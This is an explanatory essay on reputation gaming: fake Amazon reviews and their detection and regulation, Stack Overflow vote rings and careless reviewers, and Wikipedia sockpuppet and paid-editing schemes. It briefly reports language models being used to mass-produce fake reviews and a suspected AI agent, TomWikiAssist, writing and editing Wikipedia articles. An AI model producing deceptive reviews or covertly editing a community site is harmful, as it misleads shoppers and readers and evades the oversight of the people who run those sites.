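After a campaign began, the number of reviews per week nearly doubled, and the average rating in those reviews rose from 4.3 to a peak of 4.5 stars. Ratings began to fall after two weeks. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20 and stayed higher for several weeks. The product's better position in search results lasted even longer. Some of the extra sales were the recruited reviewers' own purchases, and many sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time.

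When sellers stopped buying reviews, their products' ratings fell below their starting point. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio) reports that the weekly average had dropped from 4.4 to 4.1 stars eight weeks after the last Facebook post. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when the campaign began, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star two months after it ended.

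The fall in ratings suggests that real customers were disappointed with what they bought. The end of the fake five-star reviews would by itself have returned the weekly average to about 4.3, but it fell further. Some customers may have given one star to protest an inflated rating rather than because the product was terrible, but they too had bought something worse than they expected. Chrysanthos Dellarocas showed in 2006 that, under some conditions, the sellers of good products have the most to gain from fake reviews, which would then work like advertising and might even help shoppers find good products. If that were happening on Amazon, real customers should have been pleased with their purchases.

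### A purge that worked as an experiment

Sellers tended to start campaigns when their sales were falling, and they also changed prices and advertising, so comparing sales before and after cannot isolate the effect of the reviews. In mid-March 2020, Amazon happened to delete far more reviews than usual for a short period. This helped isolate the effect because sellers who had just begun campaigns paid for reviews, but their review counts rose little or not at all.

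He and colleagues used a control group of 74 products whose campaigns began between two weeks before and one week after 15 March. They compared these with 1,307 products whose campaigns began at other times. The outcome was Amazon's sales rank, in which the best-selling product is number 1.

The unlucky sellers' rank number rose by about 22%, meaning that their sales kept slipping. The other sellers' number fell by about 16%, which is a fall of about 31% relative to the unlucky sellers' number. The working paper reports this as a reduction of 45.5%, but that is the increase that would cancel a 31% fall. Rank only puts products in order, so a change in rank does not imply an equal change in sales.

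The comparison is persuasive if the two groups were otherwise alike. The control products were older and had about twice as many reviews, so the researchers matched products on those traits. Changes in price and advertising did not differ significantly between the groups. Amazon mostly removed reviews by particular reviewers, which makes it less likely that it had singled out weak products.

The pandemic may have affected this result, since it disrupted shopping in the same weeks. The method adjusts for shocks that affected all products equally, but not for sudden shifts in demand toward some products. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with the purge dated four weeks earlier or later, and the difference disappeared. With only 74 control products, the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but bought reviews very probably raised sales.

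Amazon caught many of the fake reviews, but too late. It deleted 43% of the reviews of products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers, compared with 23% for other products. The deleted reviews had higher ratings, more photos and longer texts than the rest, so Amazon was not fooled by the usual signs of care. But the median delay before deletion was 53 days and the mean was over 100, while the median campaign lasted six days. By then the seller had usually made the extra sales, and the product's better search position survived the deletions.

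### Finding buyers through the reviewers they share

People who write fake reviews have good reason to make them sound real, so *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) looks at which reviewers reviewed which products. An honest product's reviews come from whichever of Amazon's millions of customers happen to buy it. Sellers who recruit reviewers on Facebook draw on a much smaller group of people who review for money, so their products often share reviewers.

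As a rough calculation, suppose two products each have 100 reviews. If the reviewers come at random from a million customers, the expected number who reviewed both is 100 × 100 / 1,000,000, or 0.01. If they all come from one Facebook group with 16,000 members, it is about 0.6, roughly sixty times higher. Across hundreds of products, these shared reviewers link the products with bought reviews into a dense cluster.

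The researchers built a network in which each point is a product and a line joins any two products that share a reviewer. They then calculated four numbers for each product. The simplest is how many reviewers it shares with other products. Eigenvector centrality and PageRank also account for how well connected its neighbours are. The clustering coefficient is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that share a reviewer. A product with four neighbours has six pairs of neighbours, so if three of those pairs share a reviewer, the coefficient is 0.5.

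The researchers fed these numbers to a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. They trained it on 80% of the products, with the known review buyers marked, and tested it on the other 20%. They then did the same with other kinds of evidence. The metadata included the number and timing of reviews and the share with five stars. The text version used the words most distinctive of each product's reviews.

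| Evidence used | Buyers of fake reviews it caught | Other products it wrongly flagged | Ranking score (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 80% | 16% | 0.890 |
| Metadata | 75% | 14% | 0.874 |
| Text | 56% | 7% | 0.857 |
| Images | 34% | 21% | 0.592 |
| Everything | 83% | 12% | 0.932 |

The ranking score is the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen buyer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen non-buyer, so guessing would score 0.5. The network does slightly better than the text by that measure. It catches many more buyers partly because it flags more products of every kind.

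More than 40% of the test products had bought reviews. The share is probably lower in practice, which would make false alarms a serious problem. Suppose only 100 products in 1,000 buy reviews. The network version would catch 80 of them and wrongly flag about 145 of the other 900. The text version would catch 56 and wrongly flag 64. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more buyers. The real false alarm rate may be somewhat lower than the table suggests, since some of the "other products" may have bought reviews in places nobody was monitoring.

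The better argument for using the network is that it is harder to evade. The study by He and colleagues came out two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and people wrote the fake reviews in it. A seller can now have a language model write a thousand different reviews for almost nothing, so a detector that relies on telltale words would probably do worse today. Hollenbeck already thought text was a poor guide because the writers are paid to get past Amazon's filter, as he explained in Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?*

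A language model cannot give an account a believable purchase history. Sellers in the Facebook groups accepted only people who had reviewed before, presumably because a new account looks suspicious. But if a recruit's earlier reviews were also paid for, they link the new product to the others that bought reviews. A seller can avoid that link by finding new people each time, but this costs more and loses the benefit of an established review history. Singapore's competition regulator alleges that one man sold fake reviews to about 100 businesses, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026). He used AI to write reviews but still paid reviewers on the messaging service Telegram.

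A platform without a list of known buyers can look directly for clusters of connected products. He and colleagues sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups by their network and metadata features. Two groups, with 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of the products suspected of buying reviews. This is weaker evidence than the first test because the researchers' own classifier picked out the suspects using many of the same features.

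Two of the same researchers have since extended the idea to individual reviewers. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) used only public data to identify 92% of the reviewers they had independently seen taking part in campaigns. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 belonged to products that sellers had promoted in the Facebook groups. In a collection of Amazon reviews from 2023, they estimate that nearly one in five of all five-star reviews, and about one in eight of those with the verified label, belong to networks that look like organised recruitment. These estimates count suspicious reviews, so they will include some from honest reviewers. The lower figure for verified reviews suggests that the label still helps to identify honest ones.

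### What Amazon has tried

Amazon used to let sellers give away products in return for reviews, as long as the reviewer disclosed the gift and was free to criticise the product, though few reviewers did. The website ReviewMeta calculated in 2016 that such reviews averaged 4.74 stars, compared with 4.36 for others. That October Amazon banned the practice outside its own Vine programme, in which Amazon chooses the reviewers and the seller has no say in what they write. Vine rightly removes the seller's power to reward a good review. But the ban only affected sellers who obeyed it, and three years later He and colleagues found a busy market in which sellers gave undisclosed gifts in return for five-star reviews.

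In 2015 Amazon also replaced its simple average with a model that gives more weight to recent reviews and to those from verified purchasers. This is a kind of reputation weight, and a bought review gets the extra weight on both counts. Suppose a product has 100 old reviews averaging 4.0 stars and its seller buys 20 five-star ones. A simple average rises to 4.17. If new reviews count double, the rating rises to 4.29. The same rule makes the rating fall faster once disappointed customers complain, so it favours sellers who plan to make their money quickly. Amazon says the model also considers whether a review seems trustworthy, but it does not publish the weights, and outsiders cannot tell how well that part works.

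Most of Amazon's effort goes into removal. According to RIT's *Saunders College professors co-author study on detecting fake Amazon reviews*, the company says it has more than 12,000 employees looking for fraud and blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023. Those numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how many fakes got through, but a great many did if Overgoor and colleagues are even roughly right about that year's reviews.

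Amazon also sues the brokers who sell reviews. It first sued websites that sold them in 2015, and in 2022 it sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups. A suit can close a group, but its members can join another the same day, a form of whitewashing in which a whole market takes on a new identity. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), an October 2026 report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, described a trade in Amazon and Google reviews that still operates openly, often through Facebook.

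He and his colleagues think Amazon should pursue the sellers instead, since they profit most. Banning every suspected seller would be harsh given the false alarms, and it would give sellers a reason to buy fake reviews for a rival to get the rival banned. They suggest moving suspected products down in the search results, which would take away the extra sales that make fake reviews worth buying. Mistakes would also be easier to reverse than with a ban. An honest seller would still be hurt until the mistake was fixed, though, and sellers could still buy fake reviews to get a rival's products moved down.

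### Moving reviews and corrupting trusted reviewers

A seller can also get good reviews without anyone writing a fake one. Amazon lets sellers list variations of a product, such as different colours or sizes, on one page with a shared set of reviews. Some sellers abuse this by adding a different product as a "variation" of a popular one, or by replacing the pictures and description on an old listing. A new phone charger can then appear with 2,000 positive reviews that were written about a kitchen sieve.

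The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its first case of this kind in 2023, against the vitamin maker Bountiful. According to the FTC, Bountiful had asked Amazon to treat new supplements as variations of established bestsellers, so that the new ones took on the bestsellers' ratings and badges. Bountiful paid $600,000 to settle.

The verified label and the network of reviewers don't help much against this, because the reviewers are honest customers who bought what they reviewed and have no unusual connection to one another. The product listed with their reviews has changed. A careful shopper may notice the sieves, but the star rating will not show them. To catch this, Amazon would have to check that two listings are really versions of the same product each time a seller joins them or rewrites one.

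The other attack targets reviewers with high standing. For years Amazon published a ranking of its reviewers that rewarded writing many reviews that other customers marked as helpful. A high rank made a review more persuasive, and the ranking also helped sellers find reviewers to approach. In September 2020 the Financial Times reported that most of the ten top-ranked reviewers on Amazon's British site showed signs of taking free products or money for praise. The top-ranked reviewer had posted an average of one five-star review every four hours during August. He denied posting paid reviews. Amazon then deleted about 20,000 reviews by seven of the ten.

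Some of these people may have started out honest, and others may have farmed the rank from the beginning. Either way, the ranking measured output and popularity, and free products help with both, since nobody can keep paying for six products a day to review. The helpful votes could not correct this, because most of the people who cast them had not tested the product either. Platforms tend to be more suspicious of new reviewers than of experienced ones, which He and colleagues consider sensible in general. But the network they studied also contained experienced reviewers who posted many fakes, and weighting reviewers by experience would have given those people more influence.

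### Fake reviews and the law

Buying fake reviews was already illegal in the United States as a form of deception, but an FTC rule in effect since 21 October 2024 specifies what is forbidden and allows fines. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) lists six banned practices. They include writing, selling or buying human- or AI-written reviews by people who do not exist or never had the experience they describe, and paying for a review on condition that it is positive or negative. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation.

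The fine is far larger than the profit on one review. If a review of the $25 product above brings in five sales, the seller gains about $21, so even a 1 in 2,500 chance of the full fine would make buying the review a bad bet. But the chance may be lower for many sellers. Of the roughly 70% of products for which He and colleagues found trademark records, 84% belonged to sellers in China, where an American agency will struggle to collect.

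The rule also has no ban on transferred reviews. The FTC proposed one in section 465.3 but left that section empty in the final version. It can still bring cases over transferred reviews under the general law against deception, as it did with Bountiful.

Enforcement began slowly. The FTC's first public action under the rule came on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026) explains that the letters were based on consumer complaints and information from the companies themselves, and were not findings that anyone had broken the rule.

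A much larger case followed in November 2026, when the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, reports that the FTC accused the company of misleading shoppers about whether its reviews were authentic, as well as about delivery times and the origin of its cotton. The order forbids Shein to suppress negative reviews. Shein did not admit liability. Because the payment covers all the allegations, it is hard to tell how much Shein would have paid for the reviews alone.

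Britain puts more of the burden on the platforms. Since April 2025, British law has banned fake reviews and hidden payments for reviews, and has required any business that publishes reviews to take reasonable steps to keep fakes out. The Competition and Markets Authority can decide without going to court that a company has broken the law, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A platform like Amazon can see purchases, accounts and connections that no regulator can, and regulators can fine it even when they can't reach an overseas seller.

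In June 2025, after an investigation begun under the older law, Amazon promised the authority that it would detect and remove fake reviews faster and punish the sellers and reviewers responsible. The promise also covers transferred reviews, which the authority calls catalogue abuse. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the authority had opened 20 investigations under its new powers, and that since April 2026 it had settled seven and imposed fines of more than £11.8 million. Those totals cover all of consumer law, and the targets of the six newest investigations include two airlines, a car-park operator and a driving school.

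## Stack Overflow: vote rings and careless reviewers

Members of Stack Overflow earn points mainly from one another's votes. An upvote on a question or an answer gives its author 10 points, and an answer earns another 15 if the asker accepts it. A downvote takes 2 points from the author and, if the post is an answer, 1 from the voter. A suggested edit to someone else's post earns 2 points if reviewers accept it. Members can also offer a bounty of 50 to 500 of their own points for an answer.

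A member's total determines their powers over other people's posts:

| Points | What the member may do |
|---|---|
| 15 | Vote posts up |
| 125 | Vote posts down |
| 500 | Review newcomers' first posts |
| 2,000 | Edit any post without approval and review suggested edits |
| 3,000 | Vote to close or reopen questions |
| 10,000 | See deleted posts and vote to delete closed questions |
| 20,000 | Vote to delete answers with negative scores |

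Reputation on Stack Overflow therefore gives members the right to judge other people's work, but it doesn't give their votes more weight. An upvote from a member with 15 points counts as much as one from a member with a million. This limits the influence of a huge score, but it also means that a cheat only has to get each account past a low threshold. Two new accounts are enough. One asks a question, the other answers it, and the first accepts the answer, which gives the second 15 points and the right to upvote. They then swap roles so that the first can upvote too.

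### Vote rings

Stack Overflow members discuss suspected cheating in two "meta" sites, which are forums about Stack Overflow and its sister sites. For *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021) searched both sites for the phrase "voting ring" and read 1,697 of the posts they found. Only 74 described a way of cheating, and the researchers sorted these into six types, which the published version of the paper reduces to four.

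In a vote ring, friends or fake accounts upvote one another's posts. Members described one apparent ring of students from one university, who had created dozens of accounts, posted terrible questions and answered them with mostly plagiarised text. Other cheats awarded bounties to friends, worked together to win badges, or made trivial edits for 2 points each. The remaining types of gaming harm other people's records. Some members downvote a person's posts in revenge, as eBay's sellers retaliated against buyers, and some may have worked together to get a target's questions closed.

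Vote rings came up most often, but the researchers had searched for that phrase, so the count is weak evidence of how common vote rings are. Score thresholds matter to cheats because reaching them unlocks new powers. In one case, a member with a high score placed bounties on three questions so that a friend would collect enough points to gain moderation powers.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues then wrote two algorithms to find cheats. Stack Overflow does not publish who voted for whom, so the first algorithm uses who answered whom instead. It links members who had answered each other's questions, 21,072 in all, and divides the network into groups with many links inside and few leading out. It then flags groups that are completely isolated and also behave suspiciously. The most successful version required the members of a group to have given one another at least eight answers, all within 24 hours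 of the question. It flagged 111 people in 37 groups.

The second algorithm looks for sudden jumps in score between copies of the site's database made about three months apart. Active members gained about 15 points on average. The strictest version flagged 1,858 people who had gained roughly 2,000 or more.

To check the results, the researchers searched flagged members' public histories for records of the site cancelling votes. They found such records for 73% of the people in the 37 groups and for 87% of a sample of those with the largest jumps. Averaged over all the versions they tested, the figures were 58% for the first algorithm and 78% for the second.

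These entries do not prove fraud. One of them, "User was removed", appears when someone who voted for the member has left the site, even if that person asked to leave, so members with more votes are more likely to have one. Members whom the second algorithm flagged and the check seemed to confirm had an average score of 19,190, or about 1,900 upvotes. If each upvote came from a different person and one voter in a thousand later left, 85% of such members would have an entry without any cheating. The flagged members had lost only 147 points on average, less than 1% of their scores. The check may therefore show little more than that these members were popular.

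The other entry, "Voting corrected", can appear when someone who likes one answer upvotes many others by the same author. The researchers examined a comparison group with above-average gains and found entries for only 7% of it, but they searched just three months of that group's histories.

The evidence is better for the isolated groups. The apparently confirmed cheats there had lost more points, 260 on average, although their scores were much lower. In 80% of the groups with any such entry, the site had cancelled votes while the members were still exchanging answers. The check still cannot measure how many cheats the algorithms missed, because Stack Overflow may have missed them too, and the people it banned no longer appear in the data.

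### Collecting points within the rules

Many people collect points without cheating. Ten easy answers with one upvote each earn as much as one difficult answer with ten. When a question repeats an old one, members can earn points by answering it again but get nothing for voting to close it as a duplicate. Members also earn points by asking questions. Stack Overflow's *Important Reputation Rule Changes* (2010) cut the reward for a question upvote from 10 points to 5, partly because a few members had built up sizable scores by asking hundreds or thousands of questions. The site later restored the 10 points.

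In *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?*, Wang, German and colleagues traced how 93,053 members with at least 1,000 points in 2017 had earned them. Most had earned the majority of their points from upvotes on answers, but 13.8% had earned the majority by asking questions. The median member had earned 12% of their points from a single answer and nothing from 35% of their answers. One member had earned 1,926 points from three questions and one answer, 92% of them from a single question.

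A high score can therefore mislead, but Wang and colleagues could not measure how closely points track expertise because they had no separate test of it. They did find that people with higher scores earned a larger share of their points from answers, which suggests that a score of 40,000 is a better sign of skill than a score of 1,000.

They propose a "v-index", the largest number v such that a member has v answers with at least v upvotes each. One lucky answer would count for little. A ring would need ten voters and a hundred votes to give someone an index of 10. But the index would still favour popular answers over difficult ones.

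### Reviewing for badges

Stack Overflow puts newcomers' posts, suggested edits and questions that may need closing into review queues. Members with enough points work through these queues, and the work closely resembles rating AI outputs. A reviewer sees a short text, chooses a verdict from a fixed list and moves on to the next. Two matching votes usually decide whether a suggested edit is accepted.

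Stack Overflow gave badges to people who completed many reviews, and some reviewers began approving everything without reading it. Others called them robo-reviewers. In the month or so before the site took action, they approved spam, some of which received upvotes.

A few such reviewers can do a lot of damage because they work fast. Suppose that a fifth of reviewers approve everything and the rest reject every bad edit. If everyone does the same number of reviews, about 10% of bad edits will get two approvals before two rejections. If the careless fifth do half of the reviews, 50% of bad edits will.

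Badges seem to affect a minority of users strongly. In *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (2020), Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues studied 6,916 people who earned a badge for voting on 600 questions. About 20% voted much more as they approached the target, and most of them nearly stopped voting after they reached it. More than 40% voted at a steady rate throughout.

Part of the general rise in activity that earlier studies found before a badge was a statistical illusion. People reach their 600th vote on a day when they are voting, so aligning everyone's records on that day creates a peak even if nobody changed their habits. Hoernle and colleagues counted votes without judging their quality, and reviewing badges may attract different people, so their 20% is not an estimate of how many reviewers were careless.

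### Hidden tests and what went wrong with them

Stack Overflow responded with known-answer tests, which it calls review audits. A program chooses them. To test reviewers of newcomers' posts, it uses old posts that the site deleted as spam or as very poor, and posts with many upvotes and no downvotes. It hides the real score and author to make the test harder to recognise. For suggested edits, it inserts random words that look plausible at a glance but make no sense. Reviewers who fail get a warning, and repeated failures lead to a suspension from reviewing, with longer suspensions for further offences.

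The answer key was often doubtful, because it came from other members' votes or from moderators' decisions. Visitors sometimes upvoted a post that broke the site's rules, and a reviewer who rightly objected to it then failed the test. Chris S, a moderator of the sister site Server Fault, reported failure rates above 50% in some areas and thought many of these tests could reasonably have been answered either way. In several queues, the correct answer was whatever a moderator had done, and he pointed out that moderators can be fickle.

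Reviewers could fail a test just by opening the list of reasons for closing a question, which some did only to see what others had thought. The tests annoyed some conscientious reviewers, and at least one gave up reviewing.

The tests for edits were too easy. Regular reviewers could recognise them by the nonsense in the title and how slowly the page loaded. Such a test catches people who read nothing, but someone who glances at each edit will pass it and may still approve a plausible mistake. Bad edits from real users are seldom gibberish. Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow*, read 690 rejected edits and found that about a quarter introduced errors or other harm, while more than half made changes of little value.

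A harder test would measure judgement as well as attention, but it would need a more reliable answer key than votes can provide. Some moderators asked to choose the tests by hand so that they could use clear examples of mistakes reviewers often make. Another proposal was to give new reviewers practice tests with explanations and no penalty.

People who watched the queues thought the tests worked very well despite these faults. By 2014 they reported that almost everyone who had approved posts blindly for a badge had either stopped or become a good reviewer, and that only a handful kept trying after a suspension. They may well be right, but only moderators and staff can see the full results, and a reviewer who had learned to recognise the tests would also appear to have improved.

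The tests did nothing about the motive, and passing one even counted towards the badge. In 2013 slhck, a member who wanted action against repeat offenders, welcomed a suggestion to erase their progress towards the badge from the third suspension onwards. Someone replying to *Improving Review Queues*, a later plan to change the suspensions, argued that the site was looking for reviewers in the wrong place, because the best ones care about a particular topic and mostly browse questions about it instead of working through the queues. The site built a system to use such reviewers in 2014 but turned it off in 2015.

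Reviewers could also concentrate on the edits most likely to be bad. Shanto and colleagues compared 3.3 million accepted edits with about 610,000 rejected ones and found that the best single predictor of rejection was how often reviewers had accepted the same person's earlier edits. They trained a model on this and 34 other features. The 52% of edits that the model selected for review included 81% of those that reviewers had rejected. In a smaller test, it caught 78% of the rejected edits, while three language models from 2024, given no training examples, caught 24% to 31%.

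The model learned from reviewers' decisions, so it treats a bad edit that careless reviewers approved as a good one. Shanto and colleagues suggest that a site could automatically accept low-risk edits if nobody objects within a set time. That would give people a reason to build up a good acceptance rate with trivial corrections and then use it to get a harmful edit through.

### Capped points and cancelled votes

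Stack Overflow also caps the points a member can gain from votes and accepted edits at 200 a day, and the total from edits at 1,000. Someone who relies on upvotes therefore needs at least ten days to reach the 2,000 points required for editing without approval, which gives moderators time to notice. But the daily cap does not apply to bounties or accepted answers. Members of a ring can give each other both, and twenty accepted answers in a day would add 300 points.

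A program also looks for suspicious votes every day. According to Stack Overflow's *More Voting Anomalies*, it deletes fake accounts used for voting, along with their votes, and cancels other votes that depart too far from normal patterns. The company promised not to ban or penalise anyone. This protects an author whose admirer voted too enthusiastically, but cheats lose only their false points and can try again.

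Moderators have sometimes been harsher. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues quote one who deleted a ring member's account in 2016 because it had contributed little besides coordinated votes. The person's friends had contributed more, so they lost the votes but got only a strong warning. Leniency toward contributors makes sense for a site that depends on volunteers, but it gives cheats another reason to build a good record.

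### Should the detection rules be secret?

Stack Overflow keeps the details of its vote checks secret so that people cannot work around them. If cheats knew, for example, that the checks cancelled a sixth vote for the same person in one day, they would stop at five.

The daily limit is hard to keep secret, because cheats can see which votes the program cancels. If the limit is between 1 and 32 votes, a cheat could find it in five days by testing the middle of the remaining range each day. *What is the Solution to CAREFUL Serial Down-voting?* makes a similar argument. The member who posted it had lost votes on 12 posts in three attacks within a week. The site had undone four earlier attacks on this member but had recently stopped doing so. Cancelling votes after a random delay would make the limit harder to find, but the false votes would mislead readers for longer.

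Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to challenge. People who lose points do not learn who cast the cancelled votes or exactly why the program flagged them. Mistakes are especially likely on a small site. An answer to *Does a voting fraud detection script run during the private beta?* explains that with only a few hundred votes, everyone looks like everyone else's fake account, because the same few people keep voting for one another.

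The best compromise is probably to publish what is forbidden and keep the exact limits secret. Stack Overflow does roughly this. It warns users on its help page against voting on many of one person's posts in a short time but does not say how many is too many. It does publish a limit when it wants people to stay within it. In 2010 it announced that anyone who had cast 300 votes could not downvote more than twice for every upvote, a rule that affected about six people out of more than 100,000.

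### The rules in 2026

Stack Overflow (2025) introduced "free votes" to encourage newcomers to return. These let people vote before they earn the 15 points otherwise needed to upvote or the 125 needed to downvote. Those thresholds had forced anyone with fake accounts to earn points on each one before voting with it. The risk from fake accounts now depends on how much a free vote counts towards a post's score.

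The rest of the system is largely intact. Members still need 2,000 points to edit other people's posts without approval, and the site still awards badges. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that 21 people earned the Populist badge in February, which goes to someone whose answer scores more than twice as high as the one the asker accepted. That month the site also let everyone ask opinion-based questions, which it had traditionally closed. Upvotes on answers to such questions may only mean that readers agree with the author, which makes points a weaker sign of expertise.

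## Wikipedia: hidden accounts, farmed records and banned users who return

Wikipedia has no points, but its editors earn powers. According to Wikipedia's user access levels page, an account gains its first extra rights automatically after four days and ten edits, and becomes "extended confirmed" after 30 days and 500 edits. Extended-confirmed editors can edit articles that administrators have protected because of repeated disputes, such as those about the Arab–Israeli conflict. About 7,800 articles had this protection in 2025. Extended-confirmed status is also the only formal requirement for becoming an administrator, according to Wikipedia's *Administrator elections/July 2025*. Candidates also need the approval of other editors. Administrators can delete and protect pages and block accounts.

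### Five hundred edits

The software counts edits regardless of their quality, so someone can reach 500 by adding a space to 500 articles, or by having a script do it. In May 2025, editors debated a longer waiting period in Wikipedia's *Requests for comment/Extended confirmed definition* (2025). The median extended-confirmed account had taken about a year to qualify. Administrators had blocked about 13% of extended-confirmed accounts, and 10% of those had qualified at the end of their first month, compared with 2.5% of accounts in good standing. At those rates, about 35 of every 1,000 extended-confirmed accounts qualified that early, and 13 of those 35 were later blocked, often because they belonged to banned users. Qualifying quickly is a useful warning sign, but the other 117 blocked accounts took longer.

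The proposal was to raise the wait from 30 days to 90. Supporters argued that this would hardly affect honest newcomers, since few of them make 500 edits that quickly. Opponents replied that anyone willing to make 500 edits to cause mischief would also be willing to wait two more months. Many also worried that the evidence against a returning banned user might be gone by the end of a longer wait. A few trusted editors can use a tool called CheckUser to compare the internet addresses and browser details behind different accounts, but the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, normally deletes this data after 90 days.

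Others wanted to raise the requirement from 500 edits to 1,000, so that Wikipedia would at least get 1,000 useful edits out of each cheat. That seems worse than requiring a wait, because a script can make 1,000 edits almost as easily as 500, while about a third of the people who reach 500 have never reached 1,000. Waiting is also easy for cheats, but it puts little burden on honest newcomers.

The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, reports that another discussion, involving 74 people, ended in August 2026 with the thresholds still in place and agreement on only one change, which was to count an account's age from its first edit instead of its registration. This stops people from registering a stock of accounts and leaving them unused to age, though they can get around it by making one edit with each.

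Administrators can also take the status away. In a January 2025 case in Wikipedia's arbitration enforcement log (2025), they revoked an editor's extended-confirmed rights and allowed an appeal only after 500 "substantive" edits on subjects other than the Arab–Israeli conflict. Requiring substantive edits is a better test than the automatic one, but somebody has to read them. AI is also making it easy to produce edits that look substantive. In March 2026 a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new rules, pointed out that such an agent can work 24 hours a day.

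### Selling protection from deletion

In August 2015 administrators blocked 381 accounts that had been editing secretly for money. Investigators named the case Orangemoody after the first account they found. Splinter's *Wikipedia editors just banned 381 accounts over a huge fraud* describes the scheme, based on a post by Risker, an editor who helped investigate it.

The victims included a band, a wedding photography service and several Bitcoin casinos. Each had a draft article that Wikipedia had not accepted. Drafts are public, so the ring could easily find the victims and offer to publish their articles for a fee. Once an article was up, the ring offered to protect it from vandalism and deletion for about $30 a month.

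The ring also sometimes used one account to threaten to delete an article and another to sell protection, according to ThinkProgress' *Wikipedia editors uncover extortion scam and extensive cybercrime syndicate*. According to Wikipedia's scam warning, such a ring may reject the draft or request the article's deletion before it approaches the author, and some scammers falsely claim to be administrators.

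This is the kind of extortion that eBay's buyers can attempt, but the ring had little real power over articles. Anyone can propose that Wikipedia delete an article, and nobody can guarantee that it will survive. The ring therefore didn't need a good reputation among Wikipedia's editors, only customers who could not tell who had authority there. It could find them among people whose first draft had just failed.

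Press reports often called Orangemoody bigger than the Wiki-PR case of 2013, in which a Texas consulting firm used hidden accounts to edit for its clients. Orangemoody involved more accounts but probably fewer articles. Wikipedia blocked 381 accounts in the Orangemoody case, while Splinter gives 323 for Wiki-PR and other counts say about 250. Administrators deleted 210 articles that the Orangemoody accounts had created, while Wiki-PR had created, edited or maintained thousands, according to CIO's *Wikipedia blocks 381 user accounts for dishonest editing*. Wiki-PR's clients also seem to have approached the firm, whereas Orangemoody sought out its victims.

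The count of 381 is probably too low. The accounts investigators identified had been active from April to early August, but Risker saw signs that the scheme was older. The investigation began in early July, so the 90-day limit on technical data may explain why investigators traced the scheme back only to April.

After Wiki-PR, the Foundation changed its terms of use in June 2014 to require paid editors to disclose their employer, client or affiliation. The Orangemoody accounts ignored the rule within a year. Disclosure rules mostly affect people who are willing to follow them, but this one still made enforcement easier, because administrators could block an account for hiding a payment without proving that its articles were false. The Signpost's *Orangemoody sockpuppet case sparks widespread coverage* (2015) also notes that Foundation staff took part in the investigation, while in 2013 they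 had only monitored the volunteers' work.

### The candidate with 22,000 edits

Orangemoody used many accounts for a short time, but a more patient person can spend years on one. The Signpost (2019) reported that an editor known as Icewhiz was banned indefinitely on 1 October 2019 for harassing people outside Wikipedia. About two weeks later, somebody registered an account called Eostrix.

By October 2021 Eostrix had made 22,000 edits and was a candidate for administrator. Wikipedia's *Requests for adminship/Eostrix* (2021) records the discussion. One of the two nominators had advised Eostrix earlier that year to get more experience, and was impressed when Eostrix did so. The other praised Eostrix's well-evidenced reports about other people's fake accounts. Eostrix denied having registered any other accounts, and said that an administrator's access to deleted edits would help in spotting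 links between abusive accounts.

After three days the count was 123 in favour, one against and two neutral. Then the Arbitration Committee, the elected panel of editors that handles Wikipedia's most serious disputes, blocked the candidate. The committee said on Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee noticeboard (2021) that it had determined from private evidence, some of it from CheckUser, that Eostrix was Icewhiz.

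If the committee was right, this was whitewashing followed by two years of reputation farming. The spotless record showed that Eostrix was competent, which was never in doubt, but it was not evidence of honesty, because an impostor who hoped to become an administrator had every reason to build such a record. Evidence changes the odds of honesty only if honest and dishonest people would probably have behaved differently. Both kinds of candidate would remove spam, report vandals and answer questions politely, so each of those edits multiplies the odds by about one, and 22,000 of them leave the odds roughly unchanged.

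Eostrix's record lacked the edits from which voters might have learned more. One neutral voter complained that Eostrix had never been in a real dispute over an article's content, so nobody could know how Eostrix would behave in one. Another editor replied that Wikipedia wanted bland people as administrators. The only opponent objected that Eostrix had created too few articles, a reasonable concern but one unrelated to identity.

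The 123 supporters also did not make 123 separate checks. Many cited their trust in the nominators, and one was reassured that more than 85 earlier voters had found nothing wrong. The supporters' errors were correlated because they were all looking at the same public record.

The record may also have taken less work than it seemed. One reader commenting on *The sockpuppet who ran for adminship and almost succeeded*, a Signpost article by Artoria2e5, Bri and colleagues (2021), estimated that the edits took more than 700 hours, at two minutes each. Another replied that only about 8,500 of the edits were to articles and that 84% of those were automated. The remaining article edits would have taken about 48 hours. Some readers joked that Wikipedia had got the better deal, since it received years of useful work. That is a fair argument for making people earn their powers through useful work, but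 it is less reassuring when those powers include blocking other editors.

### How investigators match accounts

Beeblebrox, a member of the committee, called the candidacy "a very determined, carefully planned attempt to fool the community". He said it failed because one colleague had pursued the case for a long time. The committee's decision was not unanimous, and outsiders cannot check it because the evidence is secret. Artoria2e5 and colleagues emailed Icewhiz, who would neither confirm nor deny the accusation. Someone claiming to be Eostrix denied it on another website.

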